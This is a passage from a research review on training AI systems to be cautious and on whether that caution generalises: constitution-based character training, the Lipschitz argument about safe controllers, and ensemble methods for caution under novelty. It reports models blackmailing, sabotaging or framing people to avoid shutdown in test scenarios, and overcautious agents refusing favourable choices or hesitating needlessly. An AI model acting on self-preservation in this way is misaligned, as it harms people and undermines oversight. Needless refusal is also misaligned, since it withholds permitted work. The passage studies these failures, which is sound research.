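Here $x$ is the question, $c$ the constitution, $y_t$ the token and $y_{<t}$ everything the student wrote before it. If the student gave the word "accept" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.3, then $\hat r_t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and training makes the word less likely. Training would make it more likely if the probabilities were reversed. After 500 steps of 128 answers each, none of which a person has to label, the student should respond much as if the constitution were still in its prompt.

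The 960 training questions covered 16 fields, from personal finance to farming, and none asked the model to choose from a list of gambles. The researchers also trained baseline models with Zhang and colleagues' three methods, which do use such choices. They ran both kinds of training on two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and two of Google's Gemma models, with 12 and 31 billion.

Besides the standard menus, the tests included five formats that none of the models had trained on. Four rewarded caution: one placed the decision inside a larger piece of work, one required a tool call, one replaced the numbers with words such as "unlikely", and one required the model to divide a budget. The fifth, called calibration, offered gambles that were correct to take but close to the agent's point of indifference, so a timid model would fail it.

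Each score below is the share of correct choices. Each character score comes from the student that did best on the standard menus, and each baseline score comes from the best of the three baselines in that setting.

| Model | Standard menus, before training | Standard menus, character | Standard menus, baseline | Four changed formats, character | Four changed formats, baseline | Calibration, character |
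|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 31B | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

The Qwen results are the best evidence for character training. On the changed formats, the character-trained students scored 0.90 and 0.95, while all the baselines scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The students had apparently learned something about gambling, whereas the baselines had learned how to answer menus. The difference is clearest on the budget question, which has no menu. There, the Qwen models trained on worked answers fell back on a short template and usually staked the whole budget on the gamble. The character-trained students typically staked 16%, close to the ideal, which was 13% in the median question.

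But the same students did rather poorly on the standard menus, which is strange if they had absorbed a general attitude of caution. The instructions may be part of the reason. Every model was instructed to think briefly and return only the chosen option on the standard test, but not in the changed formats. On the budget question, the smaller Qwen student typically wrote almost 4,000 tokens. Some of its caution may therefore be a habit of doing the arithmetic, which requires a longer response.

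The pattern reversed with Gemma. The students did best on the standard menus, but on each model at least one baseline beat them on the changed formats. The comparison also somewhat favours character training, because each student was the best of twelve, while each baseline was a single run.

The 31-billion-parameter Gemma student had a more serious problem. It got every question right in three of the changed formats, but it turned down all 64 favourable gambles in the calibration test and staked nothing on any budget question. It had evidently learned to pick whatever looked safest. Its constitution included the line about being risk-averse but not timid, and the same model took every favourable gamble when it had that constitution in its prompt. So the constitution described the intended character well enough, but distillation taught the model to prefer safe options without teaching it to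 weigh risks against gains.

### What the description changed

A constitution written as statements of identity worked better than one written as procedures on all four models. On the larger Gemma model, with no worked examples and no table of values, the identity version scored 0.83 on the standard menus and the procedural version 0.56. Adding worked examples usually made results worse. This pattern is roughly what the persona selection account predicts, but the account can't explain why the Qwen models absorbed the character so much less readily on those menus, even though every model could act it out on request.

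Dhoot and colleagues also trained models on an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral museum. This raised the larger Gemma model's score on the standard menus only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.19, and a risk-seeking constitution lowered it to 0.03. Most of the training's effect therefore came from the content of the description.

Besides changing the models' attitudes to risk, the training made all four prefer immediate rewards more often on a set of written test questions. Averaged over the twelve constitutions, the share rose from 55% to 68% on the smaller Qwen model, from 33% to 72% on the larger one, from 25% to 43% on the smaller Gemma, and from 7% to 26% on the larger. The museum character produced about half of this rise on the Qwen models, so some of it comes from the distillation. It produced little or none of the rise on the Gemma models.

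A preference for immediate reward fits a character who takes the sure $40, but it fits badly with caution about slow or delayed harm, because such caution usually means giving something up now. Thornley and MacAskill had warned of this kind of side effect. Their list of risk-avoiding characters in human writing includes people who are unambitious, timid or easily satisfied, and a model may pick up the rest of such a personality along with its caution.

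### Reasons and examples

If a model can work out new cases from what it knows about a character, explaining why an action is right should help more than showing the action. Anthropic had a practical reason to look into this, because AI models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to train this behavior out of Anthropic's models. Their main measure averages results from three test scenarios, in which the model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

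Claude Sonnet 4 fell for a trap in 22% of test cases. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant avoided traps very similar to those in the test. Even so, the rate fell only to 15%.

They then generated new answers to the practice scenarios with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to think carefully about AI's role in the world and be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training, much as distillation removes the constitution. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new ones it was more likely to discuss its values and reasons. Training on the best of these sets cut the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%. Results were similar when every set had the same number of transcripts, so the comparison is fairly well controlled.

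In the most interesting data set, the user, rather than the assistant, faces a dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the traps as training on 85 million tokens of the practice scenarios. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. So training a model only to give advice in conversation improved its behaviour when it had to act for itself, with tools.

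Training the model on advice about ethics wasn't enough, because the quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer in the training data to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without this step, the trained model still gave in to temptation in 19% of cases, hardly better than with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories had nothing to do with blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on the largest of these data sets reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers, perhaps because they get most of their knowledge from documents.

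In a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name, which supports the idea that good behaviour belongs to a character. The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar scenario may treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fall back on what fictional AIs usually do. This is encouraging for character training but also shows a weakness, since a model that stops acting as its trained character may lose its caution too.

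In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li, Nevan Wichers and colleagues apply the idea at a different stage. Midtraining comes after a model learns to predict text and before it learns to behave as an assistant. In this stage, the model trains on documents that fit the character its developers want. They hope it will then learn the later examples of good behaviour as expressions of that character. Dhoot and colleagues cite both this work and *Teaching Claude Why* as evidence that explained values generalise better than rules or demonstrations. However, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that midtraining can't make up for poor examples later in training.

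Variety in the training exercises also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took chat exercises from reinforcement learning and added tool descriptions and more complicated instructions, while leaving the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, yet the model improved faster on the traps. The gains from documents, well-reasoned answers and varied exercises added up. Character training and practice across many tasks therefore seem to complement each other, at least for language models.

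The trap scores count harmful actions, so a model could also improve them by becoming passive. In one example the researchers published, the trained model faces a shutdown, considers five options, including blackmail and raising legitimate concerns, and decides to comply because the company followed a proper process. That looks better than passivity, but one thoughtful answer can't show how often the same training makes a model hesitate for no reason.

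### Caring about other people's losses

The obvious objection to the gambling experiments is that they test how an agent handles its own losses, not harm to others. An agent that protects its own money may still endanger other people, so its caution with money is not a reason to trust it with their safety.

The results largely bear this out. When the gambles concerned hours of computing time that the agent owned, the larger Gemma model's students became much more careful, and the best of them went from choosing the cautious option in 23% of cases to 81%. When the gambles concerned lives saved, the students chose the cautious option in 14% to 18% of cases, compared with 15% before training. The smaller Gemma model's caution carried over somewhat more, with its best student going from 16% to 46%.

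This narrowness was deliberate. One trait in the constitution limits the agent's caution to its own resources and has it follow a user's preferences when handling the user's money. Thornley and MacAskill compare this to hedge fund traders, who are careful with their own pay but whose employers want them to take more risks with the fund's money. By that standard, the baselines went wrong. Tie training raised the larger Gemma model's caution with users' money from 21% to 81%, although nobody had told the model that users wanted this.

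There is also good reason not to apply the same curve to other people's lives. At $\alpha = 0.01$, it would favour a 51% chance of saving 394 people over a 50% chance of saving a million. Many people who care deeply about human life would choose to save more lives on average, so a low score on the lives questions is not a sign of indifference. Thornley and MacAskill also advise companies not to combine such risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare. A system that aimed above all to avoid terrible outcomes might refuse reasonable instructions because of some tiny risk. They suggest it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

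So the gambling experiments are better evidence about how a trait spreads than about caution over harm, the trait that matters most for safety. They would bear on that trait more directly if language models that were cautious with money also tended to be cautious about harm. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found some connection. Across 50 models, training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty also made models more averse to financial risk, and a ten percent rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by two to eight percent. They consider this effect only partly good, because it can discourage risks worth taking.

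The connection looks weaker in newer models. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued this gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral under their method. Many of the latest models treated a choice as a purely numerical problem, whatever was at stake, and their choices were surprisingly insensitive to legal or moral constraints in the scenario. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as it was more cautious and more sensitive to context. Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent.

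Caution about money also seems to carry over only so far. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, training models to be risk-averse had little effect on how often they expressed a wish for power, though one might have expected a cautious character to lose that wish.

*Teaching Claude Why* comes closer to testing caution about danger to others, because blackmail and false accusations hurt people. It also shows caution carrying over to situations quite unlike the training conversations. But the model did not have to discover that blackmail is harmful, because human writing has many stories about blackmailers and what happens to their victims. The gambling questions left even less to detect, since they listed the possible losses and gave the odds in numbers or words.

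A driver who has never seen snow on the road has no list of risks to weigh and must first suspect that there is a danger. Describing a cautious character to a model can help in such cases only if the description also covers this first step, for instance by including a habit of checking before any action that can't be undone. A model could plausibly learn that habit from a constitution, and it would often know from its training text which actions can't be undone. The harder case is a hazard unlike anything in that text, where even a very careful model might see no reason to check.

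## The case that learned safety stays tied to its training tasks

Practice across many tasks and training on a character both work only if safe behaviour in known cases is a good guide to safe behaviour in new ones. Slutzky and colleagues argue that it is a poorer guide than developers hope, because the safe way to do a task changes more sharply from one task to the next than the merely effective way does. They conclude that safe behaviour is harder to extrapolate, even for a system that is perfectly safe on every task it trained on.

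Suppose a walker wants to reach a hut on the far side of a lake covered in thin ice. If the hut were twenty metres further west, the straight path across the ice would turn by only a degree or two. The safe path follows the shore, and the same twenty metres could switch it from the eastern shore to the western one. Someone who had watched a guide walk to a few huts could work out the straight path to another hut quite accurately and still choose the wrong shore.

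Earlier experiments had found failures of this kind. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) found that agents with a perfect record in their training environments could fail dangerously in new ones. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to manage diabetes in simulated patients. Agents that stayed within the safety limits during training frequently broke them with new patients. Slutzky and colleagues wanted to know whether better training methods could prevent such failures, or whether the failures stem partly from the nature of safety.

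### How fast the right answer changes

Their argument relies on the Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest rate at which a function's output changes with its input. Here the input is a task $Q$ and the output $f(Q)$ is the right way to do it:

$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\|f(Q_1) - f(Q_2)\|}{\|Q_1 - Q_2\|}$$

Suppose a student knows the exact answer to one task, and a new task lies 0.1 away from it. If the constant is 1, the new answer is within 0.1 of the old one, but if the constant is 17, it could be up to 1.7 away, and the student needs many more examples to learn it. Several results in learning theory link a large constant to difficulty in generalising, and Slutzky and colleagues use the constant as a stand-in for that difficulty.

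The constant measures only a function's steepest change. A function that is flat almost everywhere but has one short, steep stretch has a large constant, even though a student could easily predict most of its values.

### The theorem

Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for a simple kind of control problem. Think of a boat that should hold its course. Its state $x_t$ describes how far it has strayed at step $t$, the action $u_t$ is the correction, and $w_t$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind:

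$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t$$

The state matrix $A$ determines how much of a deviation carries over to the next step. Its norm (the most it can stretch any state) is below 1, so deviations fade even without a correction. Each step adds a penalty of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, where the first term penalizes being off course and the second penalizes effort. $R$ is fixed, while $Q$ varies and defines the task, so the boat being off course may matter far more in one task than in another.

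Each task has two teachers to copy. The unsafe controller, $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$, minimises the average cost and treats the gusts as random noise that evens out. The safe controller, $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$, minimises the cost under the worst possible sequence of gusts of a given total strength. Safety in the theorem therefore means coping with trouble when it comes, which Slutzky and colleagues call risk handling. The theorem does not cover staying away from dangerous places, which they call risk avoidance.

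Under certain conditions, the two constants satisfy

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)} \cdot \text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

$\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how closely three directions align: the one in which deviations last longest, the one in which corrections work best, and the one in which effort is penalized least. Because the theorem compares the correct answers themselves, it applies even to a student that copies its teacher perfectly on every training task.

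If $\alpha$, $\|B\|$ and $\|R^{-1}\|$ are all 1 and $a$ stands for $\|A\|$, the fraction becomes $1/(6a)$. At $a = 0.01$ it is 16.7, so the safe controller's constant is at least 16.7 times as large as the unsafe one's. At $a = 0.2$ it is only 0.83, so the safe controller could have the smaller constant. The fraction exceeds 1 only when $a$ is below one sixth, meaning that at least five sixths of any deviation disappears in a single step without control. Other values of $\alpha$, $\|B\|$ and $\|R^{-1}\|$ widen this range somewhat, but the theorem's conditions never allow $a$ above 0.41. Few of the systems that people worry about settle that quickly without control.

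### Why the ratio grows

The ratio grows because its denominator shrinks. With the same quantities set to 1, the proof shows that the safe constant is at least $1/(1-a)$ and the unsafe constant at most $6a$. As $a$ falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the lower limit on the safe constant drops slightly, from 1.25 to 1.01, while the upper limit on the unsafe constant drops from 1.2 to 0.06. When deviations fade quickly by themselves, the unsafe controller, which plans for average conditions, has almost nothing to do, whatever the task. It therefore becomes nearly constant, which makes it very easy to extrapolate.

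The safe controller also does very little in such a system, so it may seem odd that its constant stays near 1. The one-dimensional case explains why. Let $q$ be the weight on being off course, and let $c$ be the share of the deviation that the controller pushes back at each step. With $B$, $D$ and $R$ all equal to 1, the worst-case cost per unit of disturbance is

$$\frac{q + c^2}{(1 - |a - c|)^2}$$

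The top adds the price of being off course to the price of effort. The bottom gets smaller as more of each deviation carries over, because gusts can then pile up. The best correction is $c = q/(1-a)$ until $c$ reaches $a$. At that point the correction exactly cancels what would have carried over, and pushing harder would overshoot, so $c$ stays at $a$ for every larger $q$. With $a = 0.1$, the two controllers make these corrections:

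| Weight on being off course, $q$ | Unsafe correction | Safe correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The safe correction changes only twice as much as the unsafe one over the whole range of tasks. But all of the safe correction's change happens in the first 9% of the range, so its Lipschitz constant (its maximum rate of change) is 11 times as large, at 1.11 against 0.10.

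A student that always answered 0.1 would be exactly right for every task with $q$ above 0.09. On the remaining tasks, its worst-case cost would exceed the best possible by at most 0.01. So a fixed cautious habit carries over almost perfectly in this example, even though the safe controller has by far the larger constant in the theorem. The exact safe answer can be hard to extrapolate even when a roughly safe one is easy, and a cautious disposition needs only the rough one. The habit does waste a little effort on tasks where being off course hardly matters, which is a mild form of over-caution.

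### Beyond the theorem's conditions

One dimension may be too favorable a case, so the experiments on larger systems matter more than the theorem. Slutzky and colleagues estimated both constants in 90 random four-dimensional systems that did not have to meet the theorem's conditions, with norms of $A$ up to 0.7. The safe constant was consistently larger, and it was also larger in eight dimensions.

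They then trained neural networks to imitate each controller in ten dimensions, with the norm of $A$ at 0.5, a setting the theorem doesn't cover. They measured imitation error as the squared distance between the network's output and the controller's, divided by the squared size of the controller's output and multiplied by 10,000. On this scale, an error of 100 means the network is typically off by about 10%.

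In one version, one student learned the safe controller and another learned the unsafe one, both directly from 64,000 training tasks. The safe controller's student fitted those tasks better, with an error of 1.21 against 13.21 for the unsafe controller's student. On new tasks, the safe controller's student had an error of 1,265.53, or about 36% off, while the other student's error was 14.16, or about 4% off. So the difficulty, which in one dimension is confined to a small part of the task range, can't be confined that way in ten dimensions.

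Some of this error may be harmless, though. In more than one dimension, several controllers can have the same worst-case cost, because only the most vulnerable direction determines it. The teacher follows one standard choice among them, so a student that drifted to another, equally safe controller would still have a high error.

### A drone and a customer database

Two more experiments test the idea in more realistic settings. In the first, a neural network flies a simulated quadcopter, modelled on a 27-gram drone, to a target within two seconds. Slutzky and colleagues trained three teachers. The unsafe teacher was trained only to reach the target. The risk-avoidance teacher also had to keep out of 25 cube-shaped no-go zones. The risk-handling teacher practised against an adversary that could push the drone with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. Student networks copied each teacher's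 flights to 30 targets and then had to match its actions on flights to 10 other targets. The researchers kept only the runs in which the students fitted their training data almost perfectly.

In the second experiment, a small student model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to create and update records in customer-management software, for example by opening an account with a given name, phone number and state. The teacher's safe version had seven rules in its prompt, such as warning the user before saving personal data, and flagging a phone number without ten digits or a due date earlier than the start date. The student was not given the rules and had to infer them from the teacher's actions. It trained on 24 kinds of task and was tested on 6 new ones. The error here is the percentage of the student's actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

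The table gives the errors on fresh examples of the training tasks and on new tasks. The linear control errors come from a version in which the student learned from individual actions on 800 tasks.

| Setting | Teacher | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Linear control | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Risk avoidance | 0.61 | 144.69 |
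| Quadcopter | Risk handling | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77% | 16.93% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48% | 25.94% |

In every setting, the students did about equally well on familiar tasks whichever teacher they copied, but the students of safe teachers did clearly worse on new ones. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that neither an agent's skill at new tasks nor its safety on fresh attempts at old tasks is evidence that it will do new tasks safely. Developers who test only one of these could easily miss the problem. Similarly, some language models refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry it out with a tool, although in that case the way of acting has changed rather than the task.

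The gap varies a lot between settings. On new targets, the student of the unsafe quadcopter teacher was typically off by about 5%, compared with 12% for risk avoidance and 14% for risk handling. That student's error was still 75 times its error on the training targets, so skill didn't carry over perfectly either.

### What the students could have known

The no-go zones stayed in the same places for every target, so this is novelty at level 1, where transfer should be easiest. Grbic and Risi's simulated agents kept much of their avoidance at this level, but they could sense the hazards with range-finders. The quadcopter's student received only the drone's own position and motion and the target's position. If none of the training flights had to go around a particular zone, the student had no way to learn from its data that the zone existed. Part of its failure may therefore come from missing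 information, without which any learner would fail, however simple the relation between task and safe flight. This explanation does not apply to risk handling, where there were no zones to discover and the error was even higher.

The customer-records result has a different weakness, which is that the student had to match the teacher's warnings word for word, even though warnings are free text. The safe teacher took 2,673 steps to do the same work that took the unsafe teacher 2,349, so roughly 12% of its steps were extra, and presumably most of those were warnings. Its student's error rate on new tasks was 9 percentage points higher than that of the unsafe teacher's student. If most of those extra errors fell on the warnings, the student may have left warnings out, which would be a real lapse in safety, or it may only have worded them slightly differently.

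The errors in the table measure how far an agent's actions differ from its teacher's, not how many harms it causes. Slutzky and colleagues had a sensible reason to use imitation error: safety rules change how much reward an agent can earn, which makes rewards hard to compare. But a drone that differs from its teacher by 12% can stay clear of every zone while one that differs by 5% clips a corner. Slutzky and colleagues had also written programs that check whether an agent in the customer database obeyed each rule. A count of broken rules on new tasks would have been better evidence about safety than the share of mismatched actions.

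### Learning by other means

The students in all these experiments learned only by copying, as Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge. A learner that copies a careful teacher sees what the teacher does but not what would have happened if the teacher had acted differently. An agent that learns from its own accidents sees what careless actions lead to, so it might form a more general idea of danger.

Trial and error doesn't guarantee that caution will carry over, since agents trained by reinforcement learning on simulated diabetes patients still broke the safety limits with new patients. Kwon and colleagues restored safety across eight learning algorithms, three types of diabetes and three age groups by adding a shield, which uses a learned model of how the patient will respond to filter out unsafe actions. For two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased the time that patients' blood sugar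 stayed in the healthy range by 13% to 14%. Predicting consequences and applying a fixed limit on what counts as harm therefore worked much better than relying on the policy's learned caution.

Language models can also learn more than the small student did. *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, from Microsoft, describes agents trained to plan, check for danger and then either act or refuse. Their rewards were based on comparisons between whole attempts. On tests that included unfamiliar kinds of task, this training cut harmful behaviour by up to half and preserved or improved performance on harmless tasks.

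The student's size and instructions matter too. It has one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it had to guess seven rules from examples. Its teacher got the same rules in writing and applied them to all 30 kinds of task without training on any of them individually. Slutzky and colleagues do not report how often the teacher made mistakes, but their experiment depends on a capable model applying written safety rules across tasks, much as supporters of character training would expect. The failure to generalise that they observed was in the small model's attempt to infer those rules from behaviour.

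### A better description of the task

Slutzky and colleagues suspect that more training on a limited set of tasks will not be enough. They suggest that systems should instead learn representations of tasks and of safety that make the relation between the two simpler. This makes sense because a Lipschitz constant depends on the representation of the tasks as well as on the tasks themselves.

The one-dimensional boat shows how much difference a task's description can make. If we replace the weight $q$ with a number $z$ that rises from 0 to 1 as $q$ rises from 0 to 0.09 and then stays at 1, the safe correction becomes $0.1z$. Its constant falls from 1.11 to 0.1, about the same as the unsafe controller's constant under the original description. Likewise, the walker's safe route flips suddenly if the task is described by a pair of map coordinates, but the rule "keep to the shore and take the shorter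 way round" covers every hut.

The difficulty remains because someone or something has to find the right description. Choosing $z$ requires knowing that the safe answer stops changing at 0.09, and keeping to the shore requires knowing that the ice is thin. The theorem doesn't show how to find such descriptions, but it doesn't rule them out, so the rival views could still be right.

Practice across many tasks might give an agent a description of situations that carries over to new dangers, if the agent learns to represent how dangerous an action is instead of memorising what to do. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARL, a method built on the idea that experience of diverse environments equips an agent to estimate risk in a new one. A language model may already have useful descriptions from human writing,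 where words like "irreversible" and "poisonous" group together situations that otherwise look nothing alike. If so, training on a character would only have to teach the model to act on those descriptions.

An agent that stops or asks for help when a task is unfamiliar avoids much of the extrapolation, because it can respond the same way whatever the task. But it must still judge which tasks are unfamiliar enough to justify asking, and an agent that asks about every new target or kind of record is of little use.

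## The case for basing caution on unfamiliarity

No training set lists every danger, so supporters of this view want AI systems to be cautious whenever a situation is unfamiliar, as a driver slows down in a first snowfall because the road looks strange. An agent would learn to notice when it doesn't know something and then fall back on an action such as stopping or asking for help. Language models that decline to answer when they are unsure follow the same idea.

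Caution based on unfamiliarity can begin before the first accident, whereas SCARED's agents had to touch hidden obstacles to locate them. But it works only if the agent can tell unfamiliar situations from familiar ones, and if unfamiliar situations are dangerous often enough to justify the interruptions.

### Why ordinary meta-training doesn't teach it

Practice across many tasks might seem to teach an agent how to act when it is unsure, since every new task begins with uncertainty. Grau-Moya and colleagues, who worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, explain why the lesson is narrower than that. Each training task has hidden features $\theta$, such as the thickness of the ice on a stream. The agent can't see them, so what it learns about an action $a$ is its average reward across the possibilities:

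$$Q(a) = \sum_\theta p(\theta) \sum_o p_\theta(o \mid a)\, r(o)$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the probability of the hidden features, $p_\theta(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$, and $r(o)$ is its reward. The outer loop favours agents that choose the action with the highest $Q$ and revise $p(\theta)$ as they observe more. Researchers call such an agent Bayes-optimal. It doesn't have to calculate probabilities internally, but it acts as if it did.

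"Optimal" here means optimal on the training distribution. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for crossing a frozen stream safely and loses 20 if the ice breaks. In training the ice breaks 2% of the time, so a crossing is worth $0.98 \times 1 - 0.02 \times 20 = 0.58$ on average, and the robot learns to cross. It then moves to a region where the ice breaks 10% of the time. A crossing there is worth $0.90 - 2.00 = -1.10$ on average, so the robot should not cross. The same is true wherever the rate is above 1 in 21. But if nothing the robot observes reveals the change, it still crosses. If every training stream had a 2% rate, even a run of accidents won't change its behaviour, because it has learned that an accident doesn't mean the next crossing is riskier.

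### Risk and ambiguity

The robot mistakenly treats an unknown probability as known. The economist Frank Knight distinguished between two kinds of uncertainty: risk, where the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and ambiguity, where they are unknown.

Daniel Ellsberg, another economist, argued that people treat the two differently. Suppose one box holds equal numbers of red and green marbles, another holds them in unknown proportions, and drawing a green marble wins a prize. People tend to choose the box with known contents, and they still choose it if the prize moves to red marbles. They seem to be avoiding the ambiguity itself, since a suspicion that the other box is mostly red would explain only the first choice.

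An agent can represent ambiguity by keeping several models of the world. Suppose the robot has three, which put the chance of the ice breaking at 1%, 2% and 8%. They value a crossing at 0.79, 0.58 and −0.68. The average is 0.23, so an agent that averages its models crosses. A more cautious agent assumes that the worst model is true:

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(a) = \min_m Q_m(a)$$

This agent values the crossing at −0.68 and stops. On a familiar stream, where the chance is near 2% under all three models, both agents cross, so the worst-case rule loses no reward there. As data accumulates, the models converge and the ambiguity becomes ordinary risk.

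However, the rule is sensitive to which models the agent keeps. A large enough collection will usually include one that predicts disaster, and an agent that always acts on that prediction will never cross anything. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent ignores what the models recommend and considers only how much they differ. If they differ too much, the agent freezes or falls back on another default.

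Aversion to risk is a poor substitute for either rule. Grau-Moya and colleagues make agents risk-averse by making worse outcomes more likely in training. They multiply the probability of each outcome by $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the value the agent places on it and $\beta$ is negative, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta = -0.1$, the robot's 2% chance of an accident would become about 14% in training. The robot would be safer in the new region, but it would also refuse to cross any of the old streams, which it had good reason to cross.

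### Learning what disagreement means

The remedy for ambiguity has two stages. First, the researchers train an ensemble of 20 agents, which learn the same familiar tasks separately from different starting weights. The agents reach nearly the same answers on those tasks because each task has only one best solution. Their answers tend to differ on unfamiliar tasks, since nothing in their training forces them to agree there.

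In the second stage, a further policy learns what to do with their answers. Its valuation of an action depends on the situation $s$ only through the valuations of the ensemble's $K$ members:

$$Q^{\text{top}}(s,a) = f\big(Q_1(s,a), \ldots, Q_K(s,a)\big)$$

This top policy trains on the familiar tasks and on some that are new to the ensemble, so it meets both agreement and disagreement.

The situation itself must be hidden from the top policy. Suppose the new training tasks contain blue marbles, which carry a one-point penalty. If the policy observes the marbles, it may learn that blue is bad, which doesn't help when a yellow one appears. With only the ensemble's valuations, it can't learn a rule about blue so easily, but it can learn that disagreement among them is bad, and yellow marbles cause disagreement too. Valuations can still reveal something about the marbles, so in the marble tests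 the researchers reduced them to an average and a spread for each action.

In these tests the agent chose between two urns of ten marbles. White marbles earned nothing, green ones earned a point and red ones lost a point. The ensemble trained on those three colours, and the top policy trained with blue marbles added. In the final test, one urn held only white marbles and the other a mixture that could include yellow ones, which were absent from all training. The ensemble's valuations spread further apart as the number of yellow marbles grew. If blue marbles had lost a point in training, the agent chose the white urn more often as yellow marbles increased. If blue marbles had earned a point or two, it chose the white urn less often as yellow marbles increased.

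The same pattern appeared when an agent walked around a room with 20 marbles on the floor, some of them in a new colour, grey. Agents that had bad experiences with blue marbles picked up fewer grey ones. They also picked up slightly fewer of the valuable green ones, because avoiding both red and grey marbles made the green ones harder to reach.

An agent can therefore use disagreement to recognize that something is new, but it has to learn from experience whether new things are bad. The method is thus partly a form of learning across tasks, with an unusually broad lesson. Developers also face an awkward choice, because most new things are harmless. An agent trained on a realistic mixture may learn to ignore disagreement, while one trained mostly on harmful surprises may avoid everything new.

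A better agent would react differently to novelty in different settings, so its top policy would need the situation itself as input. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that the top policy could then bypass the ensemble and become useless in a truly new situation. They leave that problem to future work.

### Planning for the worst guesses

Mohammedalamen and colleagues build the pessimism into the method, so their agent needs no unfamiliar examples in training. In their simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which stands for asking for help, always earns 0.25, but nobody tells the agent that this action is special. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing. An ordinary agent, which relies on one network's estimate of the rewards, asked for help with less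 than 2% of these pictures, because it usually expected a higher reward from naming one of the digits.

The cautious version begins with 2,000 networks, each trained separately to predict the rewards. A procedure called k-of-N then improves the agent's policy in rounds. Each round, it draws $N$ of the networks, finds the $k$ under which the current policy would do worst, and adjusts the policy to do better under those. With $k = N$, this improves the policy's average performance across the networks. The most cautious setting in the experiments, $k = 1$ and $N = 20$, improves its performance under the worst of 20 networks each round.

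Suppose the agent sees a boot, and 6 of its 20 networks predict a reward of 1 for answering "eight" while the other 14 predict 0. All 20 predict 0.25 for asking, because that reward never varied in training. An agent that averages the predictions gets 0.30 for "eight", so it answers. A cautious agent goes by the worst prediction for each action, which is 0 for answering and 0.25 for asking, so it asks. The cautious agent thus finds its own fallback, an action whose result doesn't depend on which network is right.

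The most cautious agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing images when it worked out a policy for each image separately, but on 29% when it worked out a policy for all 10,000 together. When the images are handled together, k-of-N looks for the network under which the policy does worst *on average*. A network that predicts a poor result from guessing on one boot may predict a good result from guessing on some shirt, so the good predictions partly offset the bad ones. An agent that plans for many situations together can therefore be less careful in each of them, even though none has become safer.

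This caution hardly reduced performance on familiar images. The agents still named 96% to 99% of new digits correctly, and the most cautious one asked for help on about 2% of them. Letters were harder to recognise as unfamiliar. When the agent worked on one image at a time, it asked for help on 68% of the letters. Those it failed to flag included o, s, i, l, j and z, which look like 0, 5, 1 and 2. The networks treated these letters as ordinary digits, so they were unlikely to disagree about them.

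In this task, the agents could always ask for help, and asking always had the same value. The method also worked in another version, where an additional signal showed whether help was available and asking when it wasn't brought a heavy penalty. The cautious agents asked often when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and instead gave answers that carried smaller penalties if wrong.

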